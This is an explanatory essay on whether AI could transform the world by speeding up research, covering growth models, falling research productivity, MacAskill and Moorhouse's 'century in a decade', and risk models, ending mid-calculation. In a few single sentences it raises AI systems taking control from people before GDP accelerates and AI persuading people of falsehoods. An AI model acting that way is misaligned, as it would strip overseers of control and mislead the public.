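# Faster technological progress as a reason advanced AI could be transformative

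## What technological progress is and how it differs from output growth

Technological progress is the growth of a society's stock of useful knowledge and methods, from how to make steel to how to sequence a genome. Much of it comes from research, and until recently people did nearly all of the research. One argument that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could change the world is that AI systems could do this work too. Companies could then add researchers by adding computers, so the amount of research would no longer depend on how many people train as scientists. Worldwide research effort, which MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) say now grows by less than 5% a year, would expand far faster, and technology would advance far faster with it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, their paper, calls the result "a century in a decade", meaning that AI would bring as much technological progress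 in ten years as the past rate would bring in a hundred.

The claim that advanced AI could speed up technological progress is about knowledge. People often confuse it with the claim that AI would make output grow much faster, which is an easy mistake because technology and output have mostly risen together over the past two centuries. But an economy can double its output without anyone learning anything new. Discoveries can also change how people live or fight wars while barely affecting economic statistics.

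The mathematician I. J. Good gave an early version of the argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one again, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. He also thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century, but no one did.

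Good's steps concern invention rather than the production of goods or services, and they cover only one field, the design of machines. The phrase "last invention" relies on the further, contested assumption that progress in machine design would carry over to medicine, energy and every other field.

MacAskill, a moral philosopher, distinguishes faster technological progress from faster economic growth in his book *What We Owe the Future* (2022). He says that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly the whole range of human intellectual work, might cause either or both.

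### Output can grow while technology stands still

Growth models write the technology level as A. The growth rate of A is the rate of technological progress. Output, written Y, is the goods and services that an economy produces in a year, and statisticians usually measure it as gross domestic product (GDP). A standard equation connects the two:

Y = A × K^c × L^(1−c)

K is capital (machines, buildings, computers) and L is labour. The exponent c lies between 0 and 1 and expresses how much capital contributes relative to labour. A value of about 0.3 is common, which leaves 0.7 for labour, the figure that Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, use. For small yearly changes the equation turns into a sum, the growth-accounting identity:

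growth of Y = growth of A + c × growth of K + (1−c) × growth of L

Suppose capital grows by 3% in a year, labour by 1% and the technology level by 1%. If capital has a weight of 0.3 and labour a weight of 0.7, output grows by 1 + (0.3 × 3) + (0.7 × 1) = 2.6%. Having more machines and more workers accounts for 1.6 percentage points of that growth.

Suppose an economy with 100 machines and 100 workers makes 100 units of goods. If it adds 100 machines of the same design and 100 workers to run them, output doubles to 200. The technology level has not changed, because the added machines and methods are copies of existing ones. If the economy adds the machines without the workers, output rises only to about 123, since the exponent on machines is 0.3 and 2^0.3 is about 1.23. Economies today cannot grow very fast just by adding equipment because the supply of workers limits them.

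AI that could substitute for workers would loosen that limit. Erdil and Besiroglu analyze a model in which technological progress stops once the AI exists, so A stays constant, but output still grows by more than 30% a year as long as AI workers are cheap enough and people save enough to keep building them.

### Technology can advance while GDP hardly moves

Statisticians cannot count useful knowledge directly, but they can observe output, capital and labour. They therefore estimate technological progress by subtracting the contributions of capital and labour from output growth. The remainder is the growth of total factor productivity (TFP), or output per combined unit of labour and capital. The method goes back to the economist Robert Solow in the 1950s, and TFP has been the usual proxy for the level of technology ever since.

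Total factor productivity (TFP) is a rough measure of technological progress. It rises when managers organise a factory better or when workers move from a badly run firm to a well-run one, even if nobody has invented anything. It also doesn't capture advances that leave measured output unchanged.

National accounts value most of what a government provides at cost, so a dollar spent on nuclear warheads adds the same to GDP as a dollar spent on artillery shells. GDP doesn't measure how much destructive power each dollar buys. Similarly, GDP includes the price of vaccine doses but not the deaths they prevent. A cheap vaccine can even lower GDP for a while, because hospitals no longer sell the treatment, although in later years the survivors go to work and add to output through labor, L. A free digital good such as an online map adds little to GDP directly, and it may drive a publisher of paper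 atlases out of business.

MacAskill and Moorhouse avoid the difficulty by defining progress without economic statistics. They count new technologies, feats of engineering, scientific breakthroughs and other intellectual advances, and their list for 1925 to 2025 includes penicillin, the atomic bomb, oral contraceptives and game theory. Because the definition is so broad, nobody can say exactly how much progress a decade contained. Calling progress "ten times faster" is therefore a judgement about a list of inventions, and reasonable people could disagree about it.

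In the 1990s, the economist William Nordhaus used artificial light to show how much technological progress ordinary statistics can miss, even in an everyday good. Official price indices had tracked the things people bought to get light, such as candles, kerosene and electricity. Nordhaus measured the light itself, in lumen-hours (brightness multiplied by time), and calculated how long an ordinary worker had to work to pay for a fixed amount. The work needed to buy 1,000 lumen-hours fell from around five hours in 1800, with tallow candles, to less than a second in 1992, with a compact fluorescent bulb.

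Conventional price indices missed most of that fall. An index compares the price of a candle with the price of the same candle a year later, so it tends to leave out the gain when households switch from candles to lamps. Nordhaus estimated that over the two centuries the conventional method had overstated the price of light roughly a thousandfold. Statisticians calculate real output by dividing spending by a price index, so overstating prices understates output and therefore TFP.

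Lighting is an extreme case. Haircuts and housing have changed much less, so it would be wrong to multiply GDP by a thousand based on lighting alone. Statistical agencies also adjust for new products better than they once did. Still, TFP tends to understate progress when a new technology replaces an old one outright, and a wave of AI-driven invention would presumably replace a great many things this way.

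### How research turns into progress

Economists who study growth describe the step from research to technology with an idea production function, an equation that gives the rate of technological progress from research effort and the technology level already reached:

growth of A = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

S is the amount of research effort, whether by humans or AI. The unit is the human-researcher equivalent, so ten AI systems that together do the work of one scientist count as one researcher. Alpha (α) is a constant that sets the scale and captures whatever the other terms leave out, such as how well universities and laboratories work.

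Lambda (λ) measures how much the rate of progress rises when more people do research at the same time. If λ is 1, doubling research effort doubles the rate of progress. Most economists expect it to be lower, because researchers duplicate one another's work. Two teams may race to the same result, or the hundredth person on a problem may find that colleagues have already tried the obvious approaches. If λ is 0.5, doubling the rate of progress takes four times the research effort.

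AI researchers that are copies of one model might duplicate each other's work more than human researchers do. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (Castellacci, Ciarli and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Song and colleagues, who compared leading models from four developers and found correlations above 0.8 between their errors in chemistry and physics. Models that make the same mistakes don't necessarily pursue the same ideas, but the finding gives some reason to expect that a million AI researchers would add less variety than a million human ones, and so that λ would be lower for them.

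Beta (β) describes how past discoveries affect future ones. If β is 0, the same research effort yields the same percentage growth in technology indefinitely. If β is above 0, new ideas get harder to find as the technology level rises. With β at 1, doubling the technology level halves the growth rate that the same number of researchers can produce. Ideas can get harder to find because people tend to make the easy discoveries first, and because each generation has more to learn before it reaches the frontier. In principle, β could be negative if old discoveries, such as better instruments, made new ones so much easier that growth sped up without extra research effort.

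The two exponents together determine what it takes to keep up a steady pace. For the rate of progress to stay constant, growth in research effort must exactly offset the growing difficulty, so λ × growth of S must equal β × growth of A. Rearranged:

growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of S

In the long run, the rate of progress depends on how fast research effort grows, and much less on how large it is. A one-off jump in the number of researchers speeds up progress immediately, but the effect fades as technology advances and new ideas get harder to find. If research effort stopped growing, progress would continue but keep slowing. For AI to accelerate progress lastingly, it would have to keep research effort growing fast. How fast it would need to grow to fit a century of progress into a decade depends on λ and β.

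### Measuring the difficulty of new ideas

Research productivity is the technological progress obtained per unit of research effort, or the growth of A divided by S. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) measures it across industries, products and firms. The numerator is a growth rate, such as the yearly growth of TFP or crop yields. The denominator is spending on research and development (R&D) divided by the wage of highly skilled workers, which is roughly the number of researchers the money could hire.

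Their best-known case is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. That pace held fairly steady for decades, but the number of researchers needed to sustain it rose more than eighteenfold from the early 1970s. Research productivity, meaning the percentage growth achieved per researcher, therefore fell by a factor of 18, or nearly 7% a year. For the US economy as a whole, Bloom and colleagues measured progress by TFP and found that research productivity had fallen by a factor of 41 since the 1930s, or a little over 5% a year. At that rate, the country has to double its research effort about every 13 years to keep growing at the same pace.

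Research productivity can fall because ideas get harder to find or because more researchers duplicate each other's work. Dividing the idea production function by S gives research productivity as α × S^(λ−1) × A^(−β). If λ is 1, adding researchers causes no duplication, and harder ideas explain the whole eighteenfold fall in research productivity for chips. If λ is 0.5, having eighteen times as many researchers would cut research productivity by a factor of 4.2 through duplication alone, and harder ideas would account for another factor of 4.2. The data do not show how much each cause contributed. This matters a good deal for a sudden influx of AI researchers, because the immediate effect of extra effort depends on λ alone.

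In the long run, only the ratio λ/β matters. Erdil and Besiroglu take an estimate of about 0.32 for US TFP from Bloom and colleagues (they write φ where the equation here has β). Research effort that grows by 4% a year then sustains technological progress of about 1.3% a year. Each time the technology level doubles, keeping the same pace requires nearly nine times as much research effort, since 2^(1/0.32) is 8.7. On this estimate, doubling the number of scientists would not permanently double the rate of progress. But falling research productivity need not cause stagnation. The US economy and its chips kept improving through those decades of decline because research effort rose to compensate.

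Economists have disputed the result on several grounds, including the choice of benchmark. *Should-Read*, a short commentary from the Washington research group Equitable Growth, questions why the benchmark should be constant percentage growth. Twenty doublings multiply the transistors on a chip about a millionfold, so a chip researcher today adds vastly more transistors than one in 1971 did, and only the percentage gain per researcher has fallen. This is a fair objection to the word "harder", but it does not change how much research is needed to sustain an exponential trend. Clancy's review for the OECD, *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, finds considerable consensus about the data themselves, in which constant research effort does not bring a constant percentage rate of improvement.

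Because TFP misses innovations such as vaccines and free maps, researchers may be as productive as ever, but mismeasurement can explain the apparent decline in their productivity only if it has been getting steadily worse. If statisticians missed the same fraction of progress in every decade, research productivity would look too low throughout and still show the same fall. Mismeasurement may have worsened, since much of recent innovation is digital, but that would need evidence.

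The most direct challenge comes from Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*. They followed the patents of all US firms over 45 years and measured separately how many ideas (patents) R&D yields and how much growth comes with those ideas. Patents per unit of R&D rose. Firms whose patenting grew faster also saw faster growth in labour productivity, and that relationship stayed fairly steady. The part of firms' growth that patents do not account for shrank. On this evidence, something other than research has slowed growth, and Bloom and colleagues, who infer ideas from growth, have mistaken its effect for a fall in research productivity. The true β would then be lower than the usual estimates, and extra research effort from AI would produce more progress than a ratio of 0.32 implies.

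A patent is a legal claim, however, and a firm can split one invention into several claims or file for smaller ones. A 2025 Census Bureau version of *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* partly addresses this problem by looking at high-quality patents separately, and it found little evidence of a decline common to all firms. Castellacci and colleagues note that critics have attacked these alternative explanations, and that the various measures of research productivity do not move together. The chip figures are the hardest to explain away, because transistor density is a physical count that does not depend on how GDP is measured or how patents are filed. In that field at least, keeping up the pace of progress has taken more and more people.

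## Why faster progress could transform the world whatever happens to output

New technologies give people new ways to help and harm each other. Oral contraceptives gave women more control over when to have children, and the atomic bomb let the crew of one aircraft destroy a city. Neither effect depended on how fast the economy was growing. If AI made inventions like these arrive ten times faster, societies would have a tenth of the time to adapt to each one before the next, even if GDP growth stayed at today's rate.

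### The last century in ten years

MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate the pace by imagining that everything people discovered between 1925 and 2025 had arrived in the decade after 1925. Events keep their order, but every interval shrinks to a tenth. Scientists discover nuclear fission in mid-1926, and the first atomic test follows around 200 days later. The United States starts the Manhattan Project in October 1926 and drops an atomic bomb on Hiroshima about three months later. The Second World War lasts about seven months. Astronauts walk on the moon in mid-1929.

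In a history compressed tenfold, the Cuban Missile Crisis, in which the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war, begins in late 1928 and lasts 31 hours instead of 13 days. President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet leader's ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that if they had needed to decide within twenty-four hours, their course would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

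Faster research would shorten the interval between one new danger and the next, but it wouldn't make a crisis ten times shorter, so the 31 hours shouldn't be read as a forecast. A crisis lasts as long as people need to deliberate and exchange messages. Seventeen years passed between Hiroshima and the missile crisis, and in that time both governments learned a good deal about living with nuclear weapons. At ten times the pace, they would have had less than two years.

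### People and institutions would keep their old pace

MacAskill and Moorhouse think faster technological progress would change the course of history because so much else would not speed up. If everything sped up equally, history would run the same course in less time. But better research tools don't make people learn or come to trust each other faster. Speeding up only technology has the same effect as slowing down only people, so they also imagine the century from 1925 to 2025 unfolding at its real pace, but with everyone awake for only one hour and forty minutes a day, a tenth of a normal waking day. Voters and generals would have a tenth of the time to understand the same inventions.

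Many institutions also run on fixed schedules, and treaties can take years to negotiate. If technology moved ten times faster, a four-year presidential term would span forty years of technological change at the old rate, so a president who took office with the weapons of 1945 would leave with those of 1985. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which must announce its advisory committee meetings at least 15 days ahead. In 2020 the key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID vaccine took place almost a month after the company announced its trial results, possibly because of that rule. At ten times the pace, a month's wait would matter as much as ten months did before.

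Governments can shorten some of these delays, as the British Parliament did when it passed the Coronavirus Act in under a week in March 2020. But some delays exist because people need time to learn what a product does. Legislators needed decades to act on leaded petrol, partly because the harm took decades to show up in people's health. A society that gets ten such products at once can't use what it learns from one to avoid mistakes with the next.

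### Cures, weapons and the order in which they arrive

Much of what faster progress would bring sooner is good. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect medical advances that greatly extend healthy life. They also note that the price of solar panels per watt has fallen more than 200-fold since 1976, and more progress of that kind would make energy cheap for people who now go without. Someone with an incurable disease would value a cure in 2035 instead of 2095 more than almost anything GDP measures.

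The same research would produce weapons. Between 1925 and the 1980s, the destructive power of the world's explosives grew about ten-thousandfold, almost entirely because of nuclear weapons. Engineered pathogens could spread faster than natural ones and resist treatment. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that a large aircraft hangar could hold one insect-sized armed drone for every person on Earth. Such an arsenal might be quick to build and easy to hide.

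Surveillance tools are harder to classify. AI that can search vast amounts of data could find a group planning a biological attack, but it could also find everyone who opposes the government. A dictator today needs soldiers and officials, who can desert him. If machines under his control did their work, he would depend on far fewer people, and an uprising would be much less likely to succeed.

The same period would bring both dangers and protections, so a lot depends on which arrive first. Equipment that detects new pathogens early, or stockpiles of protective clothing, could prevent a catastrophe, but only if they were in place before someone released an engineered virus. At present it costs much less to build and operate a swarm of drones than to defend against one, so an army that gets drones before its enemy has a defence gains an advantage from attacking.

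Defensive inventions can also make war more likely if one country gets them before its rivals. If one nuclear power built a missile shield that worked, it could strike first without fear of retaliation. A rival that expected this might attack before the shield was finished.

Faster research could by itself change the order in which technologies arrive. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to speed up fields that rely on reasoning and simulation, such as computational biology, more than fields that need slow experiments, such as drug development. If AI shortens design but not trials, defenders would tend to be held back more than attackers, because a company has to show in trials that a vaccine is safe, while someone who wants to cause harm needs no such proof and no regulator's permission. Attackers would still face some delay, since making a weapon also takes laboratory work.

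### Some inventions need millions of users and others need very few

Inventions have to be used to change anything, and adoption is often slow. MacAskill concedes part of this in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, saying that AI might invent thousands of excellent drugs but companies would still have to test them on people and get them past regulators. A cheap battery or a better crop also has to go through factories and shops, and millions of people have to decide to buy it. For most of the good things on the list, a tenfold rise in the rate of invention could therefore speed up improvements in people's lives by much less than tenfold.

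The objection is weaker when a technology needs only a few users to have a large effect. The United States tested its first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945 and destroyed Hiroshima three weeks later. It didn't have to wait for a market to develop or for the public to get used to the idea. Nor does a government need its citizens' consent to read their messages. Physical construction can still slow the development of weapons, as the first bombs required enormous plants, but one determined buyer with a large budget can pay for the plants.

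Slow adoption therefore makes the order in which technologies take effect a bigger problem. Vaccines and energy sources do most of their good after many people have adopted them, while many weapons and methods of repression take effect once a single state has them. If inventions of every kind came ten times faster but adoption did not speed up, the harmful uses could arrive well before the benefits.

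### Whether AI advice would speed up decisions too

Machines that can do research can also give advice. A president with 20 minutes to answer an ultimatum would be better off with an adviser that could read every relevant document in seconds and work through the likely replies. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to improve forecasting and the checking of arguments, and they think it could help rival states reach agreements that mistrust now prevents. For example, two AI negotiators could exchange their governments' secrets, work out a deal, and then forget everything except the deal.

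They give several reasons why this might not be enough. Some dangers would come before the advice is good enough to deal with them. AI that can persuade people of falsehoods might appear before AI that can help a society cope with mass persuasion. A small group might also use moderately capable AI to seize a government, and would then control any more capable AI that came later.

Good advice also helps only people who ask for it and act on it. In the 80,000 Hours interview, MacAskill says he expects private firms to hand decisions to AI fairly quickly and governments to lag behind because of data privacy concerns and slow procurement rules. Voters may also not accept decisions made by someone they didn't elect. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that officials could already get better advice by listening to impartial experts, but often choose advisers for their loyalty or personal connections.

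AI advice could remove most of the delay when one person has to choose between options and lacks analysis, but much less when the delay comes from getting many people to agree. A parliament debates partly to work out the best policy and partly so that the losing side accepts the result, and AI can't accept it on their behalf. Governments could narrow the gap in advance, for instance by letting civil servants in sensitive posts use the best models. MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend this because they don't expect it to happen in time otherwise.

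### Whether faster progress means less danger in total

The economists Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner challenge the idea that a faster pace is more dangerous. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, study existential catastrophes, meaning human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of welfare. They call the chance of such a catastrophe per unit of time the hazard rate. Adding up the hazard rate over all future years gives the cumulative risk, X, and the chance that humanity never suffers a catastrophe is:

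chance of survival = e^(−X)

Suppose people have to pass through a dangerous stage of technology in which the hazard rate is 0.1% a year. If the stage lasts a century, their chance of getting through is about 90%. If faster progress cuts the stage to ten years, the chance rises to 99%. Stopping progress during this stage would be worst, because people would face the same yearly risk forever. Their chance of surviving a thousand years would be 37%, and their chance of surviving five thousand would be under 1%.

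This reasoning assumes that a safer period eventually follows. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that if advanced technology never became safe, a catastrophe would be certain at any speed. They argue that it could become safe because richer societies are willing to give up more consumption for safety. Even if every new technology is riskier than the last, the hazard rate can rise at first and then fall as governments spend more on protection and impose more restrictions. Faster growth brings that safer period forward. In one illustration, with a hazard rate of 0.1% a year and technology growing at 2%, jumping ten years ahead raises the chance of long-term survival by about 0.7 percentage points, from roughly 65%.

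MacAskill and Moorhouse believe that a burst of rapid invention would significantly raise the yearly risk of a global catastrophe for many years. Even if they are right, the cumulative risk could fall, because faster progress could also shorten the dangerous stage. If the yearly risk rose fivefold, from 0.1% to 0.5%, but the stage lasted ten years instead of a hundred, the cumulative risk would halve. With a tenfold speed-up, the cumulative risk rises only if the yearly risk goes up more than tenfold.

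Faster progress could change the total risk if the risk comes from developing new technologies, and not only from living with existing ones. Trammell and Aschenbrenner model this yearly risk as proportional to the speed of development raised to a power, zeta (ζ). Progress at ten times the speed then multiplies the yearly risk by 10^ζ and divides the number of years needed for the same progress by ten, so the total risk changes by a factor of 10^(ζ−1). If ζ is 1, speed makes no difference, just as the danger in Russian roulette depends on how many times a person pulls the trigger and not on how quickly. A tenfold speed-up cuts the total risk to about a third if ζ is 0.5, and roughly triples it if ζ is 1.5. Safety policy can make faster progress safe even when ζ is somewhat above 1, because more danger at any one time gives governments a stronger reason to act.

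Nobody can estimate ζ from past existential catastrophes, since there haven't been any. The worry about overloaded institutions is a reason to think ζ is above 1. Institutions that might carefully review one new pathogen technology a year might rush each review if ten appeared in the same year.

The case for speed also assumes that everything affecting the risk accelerates together, which MacAskill and Moorhouse deny. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show how much this matters with a simple example. Let the hazard rate be A × x, where A is the technology level and x is a factor that falls over time t as (1+t)^(−2) because safety measures improve on their own schedule. If A grows as (1+t)^0.5, the cumulative risk adds up to 2 and the chance of survival is about 14%. If A grows faster, as (1+t)^1.5, the hazard rate still falls every year, but so slowly that the cumulative risk grows without limit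 and the chance of survival drops to zero. The numbers are arbitrary, but the assumption that safety keeps its old pace while technology speeds up looks a lot like a world where laboratories work faster and parliaments don't.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that their more optimistic results rely on governments choosing safety policies well, and they cite Shulman and Thornley, who argue that actual policy on existential risk falls far short. Rivalry between states could be one reason. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an online discussion of an earlier draft, a commenter objected that fear of conquest can drive states to build dangerous weapons however rich they are. Wealth doesn't remove this fear, even though it makes people value their lives more.

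In the newer version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate that minimises risk is typically above zero and "may easily be high". They add, in a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business commentary, that the safest rate can be finite when risk climbs steeply with the pace of experimentation. This is a good argument against stopping technological progress altogether, but it doesn't establish that ten times today's pace would be safer than today's pace or double it. MacAskill himself told 80,000 Hours that he expects the speed-up to be too fast and would like to slow it.

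Besides affecting safety, faster progress brings better lives sooner. Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024) considers what humanity would gain if all progress moved forward by a year, and finds that the answer depends on how humanity eventually ends. Suppose history lasts five years, with quality of life at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, for a total of 15. If progress skips ahead a year and the end date stays the same, the values become 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, for a total of 20. But if the last step is an invention that destroys everyone, skipping ahead also brings the end forward by a year. The values are then 2, 3, 4 and 5, for a total of 14, so humanity loses a year and gains nothing. The essay leaves open which kind of end is more likely. It suggests that if advancing all progress turned out to be harmful, it might be better to advance moral or institutional progress ahead of the rest,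 and perhaps even to delay technological progress.

None of this weakens the claim that the speed of invention matters whatever happens to output. Trammell and Aschenbrenner question whether faster progress is more dangerous, and if they are right, speed could determine whether humanity survives.

### What "transformative" would mean

In 2016 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or larger than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. Other writers have since preferred a numerical definition, which is easier to check. In *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, the AI forecaster Kokotajlo quotes one from Ajeya Cotra, also an AI forecaster. She thinks of transformative AI as software that causes "a tenfold acceleration in the rate of growth of the world economy", assuming that people use it wherever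 it is profitable. Kokotajlo considers economic growth the wrong thing to watch, because AI systems might take control from people before GDP accelerates.

Someone in 1800 who looked only at Britain's growth rate would have missed most of what was happening in the Industrial Revolution. The economic historians Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley estimated that British output per person grew by well under 1% a year until about 1830. By then steam engines were driving mills and pumping out mines, and villages had grown into factory towns. By 1851 about half the population of England and Wales lived in towns. Growth did pick up later, and over two centuries the rise in incomes became one of the Industrial Revolution's largest effects.

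Measured against the Industrial Revolution, faster technological progress would be transformative if it changed how most people live, or how states hold and use power, about as much as industrialisation did. This definition doesn't require any particular change in GDP. A century of progress at the past rate would plausibly meet it. Between 1925 and 2025, for example, world life expectancy roughly doubled, and nuclear weapons changed how great powers deal with each other. The same amount of change within ten years would be harder to manage.

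Several of these effects could happen without faster GDP growth. A new weapon can upset the balance of power between states while using only a small part of a military budget. A government can use AI to watch its citizens at a cost that is tiny relative to GDP. Cheap vaccines can save lives without raising GDP, and a new idea can change what people believe, as the theory of evolution did.

Other effects would require far more production, and so more factories and machines. These include giving everyone the material comfort of today's rich, building solar farms across deserts and multiplying nuclear arsenals a thousandfold. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect a century of technological progress to more than double average incomes. If that happened within ten years, incomes would grow by more than 7% a year, and the growth would probably show up in GDP before the decade was over. Weapons and surveillance,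 which need the fewest users and the least production, could change the world well before then.

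## The case for a century of progress in a decade

People who expect AI to bring a century of progress in a decade start from the premise that researchers are in short supply. It takes more than twenty years to raise and train a scientist, but seconds to copy a computer program. The supply of computers and the efficiency of AI programs have both been growing much faster than the number of scientists.

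### A shortage of minds

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, explained the idea in *The Duplicator* (2021) with a machine from a comic strip that makes instant copies of people. He pointed out that a leading biologist has far more ideas than time to test them. If she could copy herself, each copy could pursue one idea, and some could move into physics or chemistry.

Copying would also restart an old feedback loop, in which more people have more ideas, new ideas raise output, and higher output can support more people. Karnofsky thinks this loop may explain why economic growth sped up over thousands of years, although he notes that economists dispute the historical pattern. The loop broke when richer families began to have fewer children. With a copying machine, an economy could again turn extra output into more minds.

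In Karnofsky's example, 100 people produce 100 units of goods and have enough ideas to raise productivity by 5%. It takes 10 units to make one more copy of a person, so the next year 110 people produce 1.05 units each. Growth looks ordinary for a while, but eventually the numbers become too large for his spreadsheet. When he makes the population grow at a fixed percentage instead, the spreadsheet runs for about a thousand years without trouble. He adds that more minds speed up progress only if their number grows faster than new ideas get harder to find, which is the same condition as in the idea production function.

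In *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1*, Karnofsky replaces the machine with a hypothetical "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement", or PASTA, meaning one or more AI systems that can do everything people now do to advance science and technology. PASTA wouldn't need to be a single general intelligence. Some systems could design experiments, others could check papers for errors, and "manager" systems could assign the work. Computers already help researchers, but they don't start the loop because people still have to do part of the work and the number of people grows slowly.

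The argument depends heavily on AI automating all of research. Karnofsky, in *Weak point in “most important century”*, concedes that automating 99% of it might not be enough. If AI could propose experiments but not run them, or run them but not get a regulator's permission, the last 1% could hold back the rest. He replies that AI would not have to automate every field. Better computers, solar panels, mining and manufacturing robots, and space probes might be enough for explosive growth in energy, materials and computing power. That could well transform the world, but it is a narrower claim than a century of progress across all of technology, and much of it concerns output. Karnofsky also says he hasn't shown how AI would automate each step.

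### Tenfold faster discovery in biology

The best-known prediction for a single field is Dario Amodei's, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), that "powerful AI" will deliver 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine within 5 to 10 years. Amodei is a former biologist who now runs Anthropic, an AI company, so he knows the subject but also has a commercial interest in it. He defines "powerful AI" as AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, including biology and engineering, and repeats this definition in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He pictures many copies working together as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

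Amodei doesn't think intelligence solves everything. An air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring more pilots, and he wants people to ask in the same way how much extra intelligence would help with a given task. In biology he sees several limits:

- Cells can take days or weeks to grow, animal experiments can take months, and studies of people often take years.
- Clean data are scarce, because thousands of other things in a living body can hide the effect that a biologist wants to measure.
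- Living things are so complex that it is hard to change one part and predict the result.
- Clinical trials involve rules and paperwork, some of which he considers unnecessary.
- Physical laws set limits that no amount of intelligence can remove.

He expects AI to work around many of these over time, for instance by developing laboratory tests that replace animal experiments.

His case for a tenfold speed-up rests on a small number of discoveries. He estimates that biology makes about one major discovery a year, usually a new way to measure or alter living things, and that these discoveries drive more than half of the field's progress. A few researchers make most of them, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests that skill matters more than luck or long experiments. Many don't depend on one another, so AI could pursue many at once. Some could also have come earlier. Biologists had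 known about CRISPR, a bacterial defence against viruses, since the 1980s, but no one turned it into a gene-editing tool for another 25 years.

The CRISPR example is less clear than it looks. Biologists recognised CRISPR as a defence only around 2005, once they had sequenced enough viruses to notice viral DNA in the bacteria. For much of those 25 years they lacked data, which is one of the limits Amodei himself names. And successful scientists may keep making discoveries partly because success brings them money and good students. Still, few biologists would say their field has run out of good ideas to test, and many more capable researchers would probably find some important things sooner.

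Amodei is very sceptical that AI could deliver a hundred years of progress in one year, because too many experiments and new instruments would have to work the first time. He is less worried about clinical trials. Many trials are slow because the drug barely works, so researchers need thousands of patients to detect any benefit. The mRNA vaccines against COVID worked well, and regulators approved them in nine months. If most new drugs worked that well and companies tested many in parallel, a delay of about a year for each would still allow enormous progress in a decade.

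Some readers found Amodei too cautious. In *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, a commenter objected that he seems to assume AI will stay only slightly smarter than the best humans for five to ten years. Amodei partly answers this in a footnote to the essay, saying that AI will probably help build better AI, but that the other limits would reduce the effect on science. So the tenfold figure is his judgement of how far AI would overcome those limits, and he doesn't derive it from a model.

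### From more chips to more researchers

MacAskill and Moorhouse model technological progress as a whole. They put the growth of human research effort at 4% a year. For AI, they estimate how many copies of a model with a fixed level of ability the world's computers could run, and how fast that number is rising.

One reason it rises is that companies keep installing chips. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the computing power available for inference (running a model after training) grows about 2.5-fold a year. The installed computing power of chips from Nvidia, the largest supplier, has grown about 2.3-fold a year since 2019, and AI companies' revenues point to a similar figure.

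Models also need less and less computing power to do the same work. In late 2022, OpenAI charged $20 per million tokens (words or parts of words) for its model GPT-3.5. Less than three years later, a much smaller model scored better on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, at about $0.04 per million tokens. The price had fallen 500-fold, or around tenfold a year. If companies used both this tenfold gain and the 2.5-fold yearly gain to run more copies, the number of AI workers would grow 25-fold a year.

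MacAskill and Moorhouse consider this an underestimate, since companies could also run smarter models, and ability often matters more than numbers. In 1999, for example, the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat "the world", a team of tens of thousands of people who voted on moves suggested by four strong players. But in the web version of their paper, MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that larger training runs may bring smaller and smaller improvements, and that there are already signs of this.

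Research parity is the point at which AI systems together contribute as much research effort as all human researchers. There are roughly ten million human researchers, so at parity AI would add the equivalent of another ten million. A year earlier, AI would have added only about 4% to human research effort, and people might hardly have noticed. A year after parity, with AI research effort growing 25-fold and the number of human researchers growing 4%, there would be the equivalent of 250 million AI researchers alongside 10.4 million people, and total research effort would have grown 13-fold. After that, the total would grow at nearly the AI rate.

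The model assumes that the share of AI systems doing research stays roughly constant, but that share need not be a majority. The model doesn't include a date for parity, but MacAskill and Moorhouse think it likely within two decades, based on how quickly AI systems have improved at science questions and programming. They concede that good scores on such tests don't show that an AI system can replace a researcher. The decade of fast progress would begin soon after parity, or a few years later if research takes time to turn into technology.

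### How much research effort a century of progress takes

To find out how much research effort they need, MacAskill and Moorhouse use the idea production function, in which the rate of progress is proportional to S^λ × A^(−β). Following Bloom and colleagues, they set λ at 0.75 and β at 2.4. With λ at 0.75, a hundred times as much research effort makes progress about 32 times faster. When research effort grows by 4% a year, the long-run rate of progress is:

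(0.75 / 2.4) × 4% = 1.25% a year

A century in a decade means ten times this rate, or 12.5% a year. To reach it at once, S^0.75 has to rise tenfold, so research effort has to jump by:

10^(1/0.75) = 21.5

The jump alone isn't enough, because faster progress also uses up the easier ideas faster. Holding the rate at 12.5% takes research effort that grows ten times as fast as before, by 40% a year instead of 4%, since (0.75 / 2.4) × 40% is 12.5%. Over ten years, that multiplies research effort by:

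1.4^10 = 28.9

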